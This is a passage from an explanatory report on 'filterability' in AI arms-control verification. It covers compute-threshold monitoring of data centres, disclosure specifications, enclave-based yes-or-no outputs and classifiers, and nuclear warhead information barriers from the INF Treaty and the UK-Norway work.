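# Filterability in Verification: Limiting What Inspections Reveal Beyond Compliance

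## Why checking compliance can expose secrets

Arms control agreements usually include verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its promises. This may involve visiting a factory, reading a seismometer, studying satellite photographs or, for artificial intelligence, examining a log of what the chips in a data centre have been doing. Most such procedures reveal more than the checking side needs to know. Mark Daley proposed filterability as a requirement to deal with this in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on what the history of arms control implies for AI. A monitoring arrangement is filterable if it separates the answer to the agreed question (is the other side complying?) from everything else the monitor might pick up, and if the inspected side can check that the separation held.

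Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, bases the argument on a reference case he calls deliberately demanding. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run that exceeds a set amount of computation on covered chips. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and one above the threshold is forbidden unless its owner declares it and allows monitoring. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat receives a narrow selection of those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence points to a breach, the secretariat requests managed access, which is a restricted and negotiated visit.

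This agreement sets no caps, but it gives each government warning of what the other is about to train. Daley thinks it is plausible only while neither government expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and expected this would have little reason to warn the other.

The case is hypothetical, and no agreement like it was in force at the start of December 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The November dialogue was to cover a direct alert channel for serious incidents and the sharing of testing methods,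 The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that pledge will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these reported commitments requires anyone to declare a training run. Verification between the two countries is still a subject for research papers, such as Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

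### What the monitor of a data centre would learn

The inspected party is the state, company or laboratory being checked, and the verifier is the rival state, international body or auditor that checks it. The compliance claim is the exact statement at issue, in this case that no undeclared run above the threshold took place. A channel is any agreed way for information to reach the verifier, such as a visit, a sensor, a log or a mathematical proof. Collateral information is anything the verifier learns beyond the compliance claim, and a channel's leakage is the collateral information it conveys.

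To check whether a declared run stayed below the threshold, a verifier might ask for the chip inventory, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and the training workload itself. Daley argues that the same information could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

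Inspectors can check compliance only with figures that also tend to reveal secrets, so the exposure is hard to avoid. To estimate total computation, they need to know how many chips a site has and how heavily it uses them over time. Over several months, the same data also show how long the site took to bring new chips to full load after delivery, and how often it broke down. If a hall runs at capacity while its operator reports no commercial customers, inspectors may guess who the customer is. Network traffic helps them tell one large training run from many small jobs, but it can also reveal how the laboratory divides a model among thousands of processors, which competitors would like to know. Even a fully compliant state gives away all of this information, much of which it has reason to keep secret.

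### The transparency-security trade-off

Political scientists call this difficulty the transparency-security trade-off. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman introduced it, with a formal model, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examined how new monitoring technology changes it. A government signs an agreement only if it prefers the agreement to the status quo, which is often a costly arms race. The agreement must therefore reveal enough of the rival's behaviour to catch a violation, while keeping enough hidden on both sides to preserve the balance of power. More access makes violations easier to catch but makes the balance of power harder to preserve. Where a small increase in access exposes large vulnerabilities, the trade-off is severe and a state may well prefer to continue the arms race.

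Some of the exposure comes from the compliance information itself. To show that a weapon is absent from its military bases, a state has to say where the bases are, and an adversary could use that list to choose targets in a later war. Vaynman regards the trade-off in such cases as immutable. Better design of the channel can reduce only the other kind of exposure, which is incidental. An inspector visiting one battleship also sees the rest of the naval base on the way, and may carry some of its dust home on their shoes. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

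The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show how this risk can affect what a treaty covers. Seismologists could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so verifying a ban on underground tests required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

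The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the instruments. Vaynman's framework sorts their effects into unilateral monitoring, demonstrable control over information, and concealment.

Unilateral monitoring is observation that a state can carry out without its rival's consent. Satellites photograph foreign bases whether or not a treaty exists, so using the pictures to check a treaty creates no new threat, and an agreement that can be verified this way alone avoids the trade-off. In Daley's reference case, unilateral monitoring gives the verifier only some of the information it needs. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power supplies, which are large and fixed, but the pictures don't show what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, the verifier needs the inspected party's cooperation.

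Once monitoring needs the inspected party's cooperation, control over information becomes decisive. An instrument offers a high degree of control if the parties can set limits such as the resolution of its images, the direction its sensor points, and the hours it is on. Vaynman argues that these limits do little good if the inspected party cannot verify them. Any state has reason to suspect that its rival's sensor collects more than the rival admits, and if it cannot rule this out, it will decide whether to grant access by assuming the worst.

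Vaynman illustrates the difference by comparing a human inspector with a mounted camera. The host can decide where the inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, but it cannot control where the inspector looks. Even if it confiscates every notebook, it cannot determine what the inspector remembers. A camera reduces both problems because the parties can fix its line of sight and resolution.

Demonstrating an instrument can also expose the verifier's secrets. To prove that the instrument collects only what the agreement allows, the verifier may have to explain how it works, which may be secret and may teach the inspected party how to cheat. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained details of US reconnaissance satellites and could now hide missiles from them, and leaders in Congress asked whether the satellites were still good enough to verify the SALT II arms treaty.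 One solution is to use old, familiar equipment whose abilities both sides already know. The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty benefits from such familiarity because its methods are widely available, and the treaty's organisation explains them to member states and rehearses inspections with them.

Concealment, the remaining heading, can make an agreement harder or easier to reach. If a state becomes better at hiding violations, its rival will demand more intrusive access before signing. But a state that becomes better at hiding secrets unrelated to the agreement can grant that access more safely. Most new techniques probably help with both, as Vaynman concedes, and it is often hard to tell which effect is larger. A filter on a monitoring channel is meant to hide only the unrelated secrets, by prior arrangement and with the verifier's knowledge, while still letting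 the verifier check compliance.

Vaynman also applied the framework to AI as a monitoring tool and concluded that using it would, on balance, make agreements less likely. Part of that judgement relied on the brittleness of image classifiers at the time and is now dated. The part about demonstrable control has held up better. States guard their analytical systems closely, so a verifier can hardly open them up to reassure the other side. An inspected party once had a fair idea of what it needed to hide. Now it can't be sure which details are harmless, because a capable system can combine them with others, and this worry grows as the systems improve.

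### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

How much an inspection reveals depends on the technology being inspected as well as on the instruments. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, and they describe each technology by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It determines how much damage monitoring can do, because an inspector who looks at a widely used technology also sees many other things.

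Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify once the missiles were distinguishable from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads surrounded by a lot of equipment. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits that each could check from outside.

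Biotechnology is the opposite case. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspectors need close access to tell which. That access may also expose valuable commercial processes in the plant that have no connection to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification regime. Daley cautions that talks to create one also failed because of ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

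| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: states agreed limits and could check them by satellite | Warships, combat aircraft: states relied on intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections, which revealed little beyond the nuclear sector | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, space systems since 1970: almost no agreements, and none with adequate verification |

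Vaynman and Volpe drew this pattern from case histories of twenty-four technologies. They assigned the scores themselves. Their argument holds other influences constant, but they don't claim to have removed them, so the table is better read as a guide to where problems arise than as a law. They expect AI to fall in the bottom right corner, which they call a dead zone, and think the tension between detection and disclosure will doom controls on its military applications.

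Daley's reference case is a little more hopeful because it limits training runs. Military and civilian AI software may be impossible to tell apart without reading the code, but an agreement on training runs does not require inspectors to do so, because it counts computation whatever the purpose. A large run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a building to house them. Computing clusters are therefore somewhat like silos in distinguishability, but they are like fermenters in integration, since one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes in the same week. Better sensors will not solve the integration problem; if anything can, it is a restriction on what the sensors pass on.

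### Filterability

Daley takes up Vaynman's demonstrable control and extends it from single instruments to a whole monitoring regime. It is not enough, on this view, for inspectors to promise that they will ignore whatever they see by the way. Cooperative channels should make the compliance claim "technically and institutionally separable" from collateral information, and they should let the inspected party verify what the verifier collected, what it kept and what it disclosed. The technical body that runs the monitoring works from an explicit threat model, a written account of who might try to extract what, and by what means. It then has four duties:

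- It specifies what each channel can reveal beyond the compliance claim.
- It tests the leakage under repeated queries and under data fusion, the combination of a channel's output with outside sources such as satellite images, power data or job advertisements.
- It limits how long anyone may retain the information.
- It gives the inspected party evidence, in a form that party can audit, of how the information was handled.

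The duties depend on one another. An untested specification may not hold, and a test covers only the analytical methods that exist when it is run. Retention is limited because a log that looks harmless now may reveal something to a better system in five years. The audit lets the inspected party check that the other three duties are being met.

The requirement applies only to channels that the inspected party has agreed to, so it cannot limit what a national intelligence service infers from its own sources. Daley also accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, and says we can only conjecture whether anyone can meet the standard for AI data centres against a hostile state.

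Daley introduced the term "filterability" in this sense in August 2026, but the concern is much older. It arose in the dispute over three inspections or seven, and engineers have faced it in designing equipment to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead is built. Daley adds the institutional side by treating testing, retention and audit as parts of the channel, alongside the sensor.

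For AI, the technical half uses some standard tools of computer security. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, any alteration gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a sound modern formula.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data in advance without revealing them. The laboratory hashes its log together with a secret random number and gives the verifier the result. If the verifier later challenges the log, the laboratory reveals the log and the number, and the verifier recomputes the hash to confirm that the log has not changed. Without the random number, a verifier could hash every plausible chip count until one matched.

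A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. Attestation is a signed report that the hardware issues about the enclave, including a hash of the loaded program. A remote party can check the signature against a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

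Together, these tools suggest a channel for the reference case. The laboratory commits to its logs as it produces them. An enclave runs a program that both governments have read, adds up the computation recorded in the logs, and releases a single line stating whether the total passed the threshold. The logs never leave the building. Much still depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, the physical protection of the hardware, and whatever wrote the logs, since a commitment prevents later changes to a record but doesn't show that the record was true. Attestation only identifies the program. If the agreed program prints the hourly load of every chip, a genuine enclave will release that too, so the two governments have to agree on what the program may output before the hardware is useful to them.

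## Specifying what a channel may disclose

The two governments can record that decision in a disclosure specification, a document that sets out what each channel may pass to the verifier and in what form. To write one, the parties first name the adversary, then state the compliance claim exactly, list the secrets to protect, list everything the verifier could observe, decide which outputs to permit, and agree on what happens if a result is ambiguous.

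Rivals have accepted limits of this kind before. Members of the Treaty on Open Skies may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with agreed sensors at agreed resolutions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the observed country can inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carries nothing else, or can supply an aircraft of its own. Specifying what a data centre may disclose takes more work than stating a camera's resolution, which a treaty can do in one line, because a data centre gives off information in many more forms.

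### The adversary, the claim and the secrets

Research on AI verification often treats the inspected party as the adversary, since it may want to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a state that has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars to defeat the monitoring. A disclosure specification has to treat the verifier as an adversary too. If the verifier is a rival state, the drafters should assume that it has a comparable budget, has its own satellites and informants, and is willing to keep every answer for years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries. The distinction matters because a channel that hides a laboratory's methods from a competing company may not hide them from an intelligence service.

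The parties must next make the compliance claim precise, because "no undeclared run above the threshold took place" leaves a lot open. Daley asks how large a run the regime must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how inspectors should add up a run that several sites share. The parties also need to define an operation. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a laboratory that reports 10^25 operations may have performed 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. If the rule counts only the operations that the model strictly needs, the verifier has to learn how the laboratory manages memory before it can reconcile the two figures. Counting every operation the chips perform removes that need, so careful wording can protect a secret before anyone installs equipment.

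The list of secrets is awkward to write because a full list would itself help the rival. A government that asks for special protection for one hall reveals that the hall matters. One way round this is to list broad categories that any large operator would want to protect, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training data, customers' identities and the schedule of experiments. Each government can keep a more detailed list at home and use it to decide which outputs it can accept. The categories should include state secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) plan for the hard case, in which a treaty covers even the secret AI work of armed forces and intelligence agencies.

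### What the verifier could observe

The drafters then list the observables, which are everything that could reach the verifier, whether or not anyone intends to send it. Some are side channels, such as timing or power use, which reveal information unintentionally. If a program takes longer to answer after a busy month, the verifier can estimate the length of the log from the delay, even when the answer is just "yes". The parties can prevent this by fixing the time of the reply and the length of the message.

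For the compute threshold, most of the observables are used for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator shows that permitted work took up so much of its chips' time that too little remained for a violation. The table below applies this to the reference case. Its last column gives the narrowest output that would still be useful.

| Observable | What it adds to the check | What else it reveals | Output the parties could permit |
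|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | A ceiling on the computation the site could perform | The size and growth of the national stock, and which suppliers delivered it | Whether a random sample of serial numbers matches the declaration |
| **Interconnection** | Whether the chips could work together on one large run | How the operator designs its clusters, and where their bottlenecks lie | Whether any group of chips with fast links exceeds an agreed size |
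| **Utilisation** | How much of the ceiling the site used | Outages, spare capacity and sudden bursts of work | One total for the period, with no hourly values |
| **Power** | A check on utilisation that does not rely on the chips' own reports | The efficiency of the hardware and the daily rhythm of the site | Whether the reading fits the declared total |
| **Network traffic** | Evidence of one large run rather than many small jobs | How the laboratory divides a model among its chips | Whether the pattern fits the declared type of work |
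| **Workload records** | Which operations belong to which run | Code, data, model design, customers and the pace of experiments | Whether any single run passed the threshold |

The workload records are both the most useful entry and the most dangerous. The threshold applies to a single run, and without the records nobody can tell whether a busy site carried out one forbidden run or many permitted ones. A specification that omits them needs another way to rule out a forbidden run.

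Changing a data centre's physical layout can sometimes reduce what inspectors need to see. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside it. Training a large model across many pods would require continually moving huge updates between them, while a pod that only runs a finished model needs to send and receive little more than text. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without reading the operator's code. The slow links would hamper some permitted work, such as generating video, and better methods of training across distant sites could make them ineffective. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes the same difference in traffic between training and running models with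 2025 algorithms. It also argues that less invasive monitoring of the most sensitive clusters would make an agreement easier to accept.

### Three ways to report the same quarter

Once the parties know what they want to measure, they have to choose how much detail to report. Suppose a site has declared 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. In a 90-day quarter (about 7.8 million seconds), the site could perform at most 20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 operations. It performs 6.2 × 10^25. A program inside the building adds up the operations and could report the total in any of three forms.

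| Form of output | What the verifier receives | What it can work out about average use of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes or no** | The total was below the threshold | Under 64% |
| **Coarse band** | The total was between 5 and 7.5 × 10^25 | Between 32% and 48% |
| **Exact figure** | The total was 6.2 × 10^25 | 40% |

The verifier calculates the last column by dividing the reported total by the site's ceiling, which it knows from the chip declaration. Even the yes-or-no answer reveals a little about how busy the site was, and the exact figure shows precisely how busy. A series of exact figures would also show the operator's plans changing from quarter to quarter.

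Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat a yes-or-no answer as the minimum output. Each answer conveys at most one bit, but the bits add up if the verifier asks again every quarter. Stealing a large model's weights or a full dataset might require terabytes of output, so a cap far below that size protects the weights. However, the paper points out that a few kilobytes could still leak an algorithm or a small amount of training data. The specification should therefore fix the content of the message as well as its length.

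Narrow answers also make some violations harder to see. If the site performs 6.2 × 10^25 operations in each of two consecutive quarters, and all of them belong to one run, that run reaches 1.24 × 10^26 and breaks the rule. A verifier that received yes-or-no answers would have two reports that showed no violation. A verifier that received bands would know that the two quarters together came to between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10^26, and would have reason to ask whether they contained a single run. A site total can also raise a false alarm. If the same site ran at 70% of capacity on thousands of small jobs, it would pass 10^26 operations without any large run.

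The parties can solve both problems without widening the output by having the program keep a running total for each training run, carry it over from one quarter to the next, and report only whether any run has passed the threshold. The verifier then gets the one bit it needs, but it has to trust the program with more of the work, and the program needs the workload records to do it. A run that uses several sites raises the same difficulty, because the programs at those sites would have to exchange their subtotals.

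### A classifier with two possible answers

Scher and Thiergart apply the two-answer format to a harder problem, an agreement on what states may do with models they have already trained. Country X builds a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, and country Y must run it on all inputs and outputs of its models. Y can verify that the classifier sends back only a small amount of information, for example "permitted" or "not permitted". X never sees the permitted material. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the system would take one or two years to develop and would probably add less than 10% to the cost of running the models.

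Material that receives a verdict of "not permitted" goes to further inspection, for instance by a multinational committee whose computers are not connected to any network. Scher and Thiergart regard this human check as critical because no classifier will be perfectly reliable. They concede that it may be hard to arrange without leaking sensitive information, since the committee has to read what Y typed.

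They think the classifier could miss most forbidden queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would take many queries and discovering even one would have grave consequences. If it catches only one forbidden query in twenty, and each query's chance of detection is independent, the probability of catching at least one of a hundred is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The true figure would be lower because the chances are not independent, since a cheater can reuse a wording that passes.

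The wording of the rule affects what the classifier has to examine. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on all queries about cybersecurity to be easier to enforce than a ban on queries that serve offensive cyber operations. The narrower ban requires the classifier to judge intent, which will send more doubtful cases to the committee. The broader ban forbids more legitimate work but may expose less of it.

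This design meets only part of Daley's standard. X hides the classifier's workings and verdicts from Y, which could otherwise learn to evade them. Y can check how much information leaves the building, but not what the answer means. If X had secretly trained the classifier to flag any mention of a particular submarine, X would learn from a verdict of "not permitted" that a query had mentioned it. Any representatives Y has on the committee would notice that the flagged queries broke no rule, but only after X had received the information. A neutral body could build the classifier instead, or inspect it on Y's behalf, but X and Y would then both have to trust that body.

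### After an ambiguous result

A specification that covers only normal output is incomplete, because the largest disclosures are likely to occur when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to inconclusive evidence. The verifier can first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in earlier arms control agreements. It can then focus its existing methods on the suspicious site, for example by sampling more of the workloads there.

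If doubts remain, the verifier can ask for more intrusive access. With the inspected party's cooperation, the compliance tests could return larger outputs, or people as well as programs could examine the declarations. Baker and colleagues would first have the inspected party's own staff do this, since they may already have access to the material. The verifier's inspectors would read the code only as a last step, which would end its confidentiality.

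A pause can limit the danger without disclosing more. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. The verifier would then know that no violation was under way on those machines, and the operator would lose money but reveal no secrets. A laboratory that values its training methods more than two weeks of output might prefer a pause to an inspection, so the parties could agree in advance to offer the choice.

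The parties also have to decide who can start an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that none has yet done so. States may be reluctant to accuse one another openly, particularly when the suspect has a powerful ally. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, proposes automatic triggers instead, so that an anomaly in the computing data leads to an inspection without an accusation. An automatic trigger could also protect the inspected party, because its rival would not choose the time and place of the visit. For this to work, the parties have to write down which anomalies count and which outputs are permitted at each stage. They can also define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that a cheater cannot escape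 by objecting to every request.

### The rule determines how much the parties can separate

Some rules are much easier to verify without exposing secrets than others. Baker and colleagues show that verifying a cap on the computing power a state may own requires no information about how the state uses it. The verifier must confirm the declared chips and search for undeclared clusters, but it can ignore utilisation, network traffic and workload records, which are the most sensitive rows in the table. A threshold on training runs makes that information necessary again, but a program can still check compliance by counting operations.

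Limits on AI research are harder to check because the relevant fact is the content of an idea, and research leaves much less physical evidence than a large training run. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than that of eight high-end chips. Proving that an idea works at scale takes far more computing power, but a verifier who waits for that stage will miss the earlier research. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that might help, from whistleblower schemes to automated code review.

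The verifier therefore has to look at code, experiment logs and research documents. Scher suggests that an AI system could read them and release only findings about compliance, such as that the code contains a new and therefore forbidden training algorithm. Human inspectors would read the material only if the case escalated. From even this short finding, a rival could still learn that the laboratory has a new training algorithm, which is valuable information. The AI system must also decide whether an unfamiliar method falls under the ban, so it could escalate many compliant projects to human inspectors, and these would tend to be the most original ones.

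Rules on AI inside weapons raise a different difficulty because the inspected object is itself a military secret. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) considers a rule that a human must decide whether to use force, and proposes dividing a weapon's software into zones. Inspectors may read the code in verification zones, which would include the subsystem that fires the weapon, but not in quarantine zones, which might hold the operating system and other sensitive software. They then trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. If any instruction can come from a quarantine zone, they assume that an AI could have sent it, and the weapon fails the inspection.

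Compute accounting relies on the same presumption, since it counts chip time that the operator can't explain as time available for a violation. In both cases the inspected party may keep a secret, but the inspector then assumes that the secret could hide a violation. This is tolerable for a data centre, because a few unexplained hours are too short for a large run. A weapon's designers can keep less secret, because a single hidden path to the firing subsystem is enough to break the rule, and the subsystem itself may be secret.

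Harack and colleagues reached a similar ranking in 2025. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and still limited after the same effort.

### What narrower outputs cost

The parties can narrow a channel either by measuring precisely inside the building and releasing only a short answer, or by using a crude instrument that never collects the detail. A yes-or-no answer based on a precise measurement need not miss any violation of the rule it covers, but the verifier can no longer compare the figure with its own evidence. For example, it might notice that a reported total of 6.2 × 10^25 was implausible for the electricity the site had bought, but it can check less if it is told only "yes". A crude instrument requires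 less trust, because the inspected party can see that it cannot record the secret, but its errors directly affect the verdict.

Suppose the instrument can be wrong by 20% in either direction and the threshold is again 10^26. If the parties set the alarm at a reading of 8 × 10^25, they will catch every violation, but a compliant run of 7 × 10^25 may set it off. If they set it at 1.2 × 10^26, no compliant run will trigger it, but a forbidden run of 1.4 × 10^26 may go undetected. Only a better instrument can remove both errors, and it may reveal more. The specification should therefore state the alarm level and the error each side has agreed to accept.

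The size of these errors in practice is uncertain. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network bandwidth have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain the amount of computation only weakly, so relying on such a coarse sensor leaves a verifier with considerable uncertainty.

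False alarms also affect confidentiality. If 500 compliant sites report every month and the check wrongly flags 1% of reports, it produces 60 false alarms a year, and each may lead to questions, extra sampling or a committee reading the operator's records. The information compliant operators disclose during this follow-up is part of the channel's leakage. A noisy yes-or-no check can therefore disclose more over a year than a coarse band that settles most doubtful cases without an inspection.

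## Information barriers and managed access in weapons inspections

Weapons inspectors have experience with both ways of limiting what an inspection reveals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they used a crude instrument that could tell two missiles apart but revealed little about warhead design. Engineers have also built devices that measure nuclear material precisely but display only a short answer. No state has yet used such a device under an agreement with another state to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled.

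### Counting neutrons through a missile canister

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled on trucks and came from the same factory at Votkinsk. American inspectors therefore had to make sure that no SS-20 left the factory hidden inside a slightly larger SS-25, as The Moscow Times (2012) recounted.

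The treaty dealt with this through portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch the exits of a plant. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* An inspector at the gate can see what a factory ships without seeing how it is made. Inspectors still learn the number of permitted missiles, because they cannot check every truck without also counting the missiles.

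Deployed missiles needed another check because the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Each SS-25 would sit on its launcher in a sealed canister, and the Americans argued that a canister could conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how, after long discussion, the Soviet side agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons that came through the canister. The SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type to take benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot.

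At later inspections the team measured only the outside of each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading came within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for the host to open, whatever the readings. Visits were limited to 24 hours and ten inspectors. Each side could make 20 such short-notice visits a year for the first three years, and both used their full quota.

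The wide tolerance worked because the two missiles differed so much. If their warheads were similar, three would emit about three times as many neutrons as one, which is far outside a 50% margin. A more precise instrument would have added little to the check and might have revealed more about the warheads. The inspectors saw the readings and took them home, so the host relied for protection on how little the instrument could measure. The random opening guarded against tricks that could fool the detector, such as hidden shielding, but it required the host to show inspectors one permitted missile per visit.

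These measurements were the treaty's only provision on the nuclear components of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. The later New START treaty used neutron detectors to check an easier claim, that an object was not nuclear, as *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reported. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a rehearsal of a similar check for an imagined agreement to clear nuclear weapons out of storage sites. If the object contains no nuclear material, the reading can't reveal a warhead design, so inspectors can look at the reading directly. They can't do this when the host claims that the object is a warhead.

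### A measurement that inspectors never see

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited deployed strategic warheads but did not count those in storage or retirement (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object a state offers for destruction is a real warhead, since the state could otherwise destroy fakes and keep its weapons. The radiation that would prove this also carries information about the warhead's materials and shape. A rival could use that information to model the weapon's weaknesses, and a state without nuclear weapons could use it to build one.

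An information barrier is meant to limit what an inspection reveals beyond compliance. A radiation detector stands next to the container and sends its signal to a processor in a sealed case. The processor calculates a property of the object inside the container, compares it with a limit the parties agreed on in advance, and switches on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees.

The agreed test can be an attribute test or a template test. An attribute test checks general properties of a warhead. The Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002, checked for plutonium, a minimum mass, and a certain mixture of isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight). A template test compares the object's full radiation signature with that of a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

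Attribute tests are easier to arrange because they need no reference warhead, but they are easier to fool. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties have fixed the limits, the host knows exactly which substitutes will pass. The limits may themselves be sensitive because they have to describe real warheads. A template is much harder to imitate and can distinguish between types of warhead, but somebody must first establish that the reference warhead is real, and its signature is highly classified.

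### The double trust problem

Both the host and the inspector have to trust the device. Before the device goes near a warhead, the host must be sure that it will not pass secrets to the inspector, a process that engineers call certification. The inspector must be sure that a green light reflects a genuine measurement, which they call authentication. The device usually stays in the host's custody between inspections, so the host could have altered it to show green for any object. If the inspector takes it away to check, it could come back with a hidden memory or transmitter.

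Modern electronics make information barriers harder to authenticate. Kowitt and colleagues note that an information barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far smaller than X-ray imaging can resolve. Neither side can confirm by looking that such a chip contains only the circuits on the agreed plan. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger, but the parties would still have to authenticate the software.

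In another approach, the inspector supplies *n* identical instruments, the host picks all but two at random and takes them apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two. Kowitt and colleagues give the chance of an undetected substitution as 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten instruments. This is the chance that both remaining instruments are tampered with if the inspector tampered with exactly two. But an inspector who wants to steal a secret may need only one tampered instrument, and one among ten would remain with a probability of 2 in 10. To be equally safe, the host would need many more copies or a further check on the last two.

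The inspector also needs to recognise the instrument after the host has handled it. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) proposes a detector with a complex optical structure. Before handing it over, the inspector shines a laser into it from random positions and angles and keeps a private list of the responses, which would be different for a replacement. The host can destroy a random sample of the detectors to look for anything hidden inside.

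### What Britain and Norway built

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to develop an information barrier, the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and one without had attempted such research together. Their device performs an attribute test. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies depend on its isotopes, and the processor uses these energies to estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Because the exact ratio in a warhead may be secret, the device reports only whether it exceeds an agreed threshold for weapons-grade material.

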